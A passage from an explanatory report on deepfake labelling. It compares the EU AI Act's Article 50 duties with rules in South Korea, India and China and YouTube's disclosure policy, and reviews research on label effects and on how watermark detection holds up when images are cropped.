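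The guidelines don't say how large the deceived group must be. If 7% is enough, almost any photorealistic picture qualifies unless its setting makes clear that it isn't meant literally. The rule would then be easier to apply than it looks, since a deployer who is unsure should label the picture. The perception test would mainly exempt film scenery, video games and obvious fantasy.

### Art and satire

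A deepfake that forms part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work must still be disclosed, but in a way that does not spoil the work. One example in the guidelines is a manipulated picture that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock their policies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the Act with the guidelines and the code, a notice in a film's end credits is not enough by itself.

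The word "evidently" also calls for a judgement about viewers, who must be able to tell what kind of work they are seeing. Ambiguous works need the full label, as do works that are also meant to inform. This is a problem for deadpan satire, which depends on the audience briefly believing it. US federal law deals with the same problem by excluding unrealistic images from its forgery offence. The EU can cover more because it requires only a label, whereas the US offence can lead to prison.

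### Whom the label duty leaves out

The largest gap in the EU's label duty concerns who must label, not what viewers perceive. According to the European Commission's guidelines, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the Act does not cover someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and posts them on social media. That person becomes a deployer only if the activity is professional, for example because it regularly earns money. Platforms that only host the deepfakes aren't deployers either. The guidelines strongly encourage platforms to preserve marks and labels, and the EU's separate Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms may take against serious risks.

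A private person who posts a fake bombing to frighten people therefore has no duty to label it, although a cheese manufacturer has to consider whether its mice look real enough to need a label. The exclusion is understandable, since few authorities would want to police family jokes, but it covers many of the people most likely to mislead others. People who set out to deceive would probably ignore the duty even if it applied to them.

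### Korea, India, China and YouTube

Other rules set a threshold in similar words but place the duty on different people.

| Rule | When an item needs a label | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | It would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person | Professional users of AI |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | It is difficult to distinguish from reality | Companies that supply AI services |
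| India, 2026 amendment to its internet rules | It looks real, and people are likely to perceive it as indistinguishable from a real person or event | Online services, including platforms |
| China, labelling measures | It comes from a type of service that may confuse or mislead the public | AI services and platforms |
| YouTube, disclosure policy | A viewer could easily mistake it for a real person, place or event | The person who uploads it |

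South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the Act treats someone who uses an AI tool to make their own content as a user, with no duty to label it. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is exempt, and so, generally, is a film producer. In the EU, both would usually be deployers. The Korean duty falls on whoever supplies the tool, which is easier to enforce because there are far fewer suppliers than users. But the Act gives no grounds for punishing a user who removes the label. A bill in the National Assembly would impose labelling duties on those who publish advertisements.

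In Korea, deepfakes must carry a label that people can recognise, not just a hidden mark, and a video must normally show its label throughout. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled* describes the requirement for a recognisable label as having no exceptions. According to Shin & Kim, however, artistic works may carry the notice at a different time or in a form that does not interrupt viewing. Korean companies must also consider their main users' age and physical abilities, but only when deciding how to present the notice. In the EU, the audience's age also affects whether a notice is needed at all.

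India's rules, in force since February 2026, have the wording closest to the American term "indistinguishable", but they depend only on whether people are likely to perceive an item that way, not on whether they could pick it out beside a photograph. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether an item is synthetic and use technical checks to verify the answer.

China's measures, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on the output of kinds of service that could confuse the public, such as face-swapping and voice imitation, and hidden marks in the metadata of synthetic files generally. Platforms must look for those marks and warn viewers when they find one. Because the rules don't require judging each item, a company has less room to argue that nobody would believe a picture it made, but many harmless items are labelled too.

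YouTube's policy, introduced in March 2024, requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes but not animation, beauty filters or AI help with a script. It applies to Sora users, whom Korean law exempts, and hobbyists, whom EU law exempts, so it covers a wider range of people than the other four rules. The policy depends on uploaders' honesty, although YouTube can add a label itself.

### Who decides, and what happens as fakes improve

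In each of these systems, the first person to judge how convincing an item is will usually be someone who helped make or publish it. That person knows it is synthetic, so they may find its flaws obvious, and they may also prefer not to label it. None of the rules requires a test on viewers. An EU authority can later overrule the deployer, and any member of the public can prompt a review by complaining, but someone must first suspect the item.

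Like the American threshold for images, these duties cover more content as generators improve. They could cover less if viewers stop expecting content to be real, because the EU guidelines say that content might not falsely appear authentic where its audience does not expect authenticity. People are already becoming more suspicious, as Müller and Choong found with speech and Elmas with pictures on Reddit. A deployer could eventually argue that nobody on a particular platform expects a video to be real.

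For chatbots, the guidelines rule out that argument by stating that general awareness of AI is not recognition. They don't say this for deepfakes, and it would be worth adding. Otherwise, if the public learns to doubt everything, it could lose its right to have deepfakes labelled.

### Whether labels work

Even a label that everyone sees may not undo the effect of a video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of someone seeming to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants who had been told that the video was fake still let it influence their judgement of the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. This supports the view of the members of Meta's Oversight Board who thought no label could repair the edited clip of President Biden and his granddaughter.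 Article 50 requires only disclosure, so it offers little to a person already harmed by a labelled fake, though privacy and defamation laws may help.

Labels also affect items that don't carry them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. Readers judged the unmarked false headlines slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did, presumably because they took the lack of a warning to mean that somebody had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked true headlines as verified. These warnings marked headlines as false rather than as made with AI, so the effect of AI labels may differ. But the risk seems greater under Article 50, because the unlabelled items will include fakes by people whom the law exempts or who ignore it.

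A third problem is that readers take "AI-generated" as a sign of inaccuracy. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines with that label as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. A publisher who labels a truthful AI summary therefore loses some credibility, which gives other publishers a reason not to label theirs.

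Hidden marks avoid these effects but have to survive ordinary handling. In July 2026 Meta previewed a tool that looks for the invisible watermark in pictures from its Muse Image generator, and said on its website that the tool worked on cropped images. In a test for Reuters, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, Vyas and Davis (2026) made 40 pictures with Muse Image. The tool verified all 40 originals, but after the reporters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, it failed to verify 22 (55%). With so few pictures, the true failure rate for such crops could be from about 40% to 70%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

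These were severe crops, but people routinely cut a phone picture down that far to fit a post. A failed check is also easy to misread. If half of a set of cropped pictures came from Muse Image and half were photographs, about 35% of those the tool could not verify would still be from Muse Image. Barrington, who led the study of voice clones, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on none. That is right for a platform that screens millions of pictures, but a person checking one picture needs to know that it could still be AI-generated if the tool can't verify it.

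Muse Image came out before 2 August, so if Meta offered it in the EU by then, it had until December to comply. The guidelines require marking to withstand both common alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as technically feasible. No comparable test has yet measured how well providers met the December deadline.

A simpler problem with visible labels is that people leave them off. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI for the US midterm campaign by 11 October 2026. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% did not disclose it. The true share is probably higher, because advertisements that disclose their use of AI are much easier to find. Article 50 does not apply to American campaigns, and the count does not show how many of these advertisements broke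 a rule that did apply. But a voter who saw a few labelled advertisements and concluded that AI advertisements carry labels would have been wrong about most of the videos the project found.
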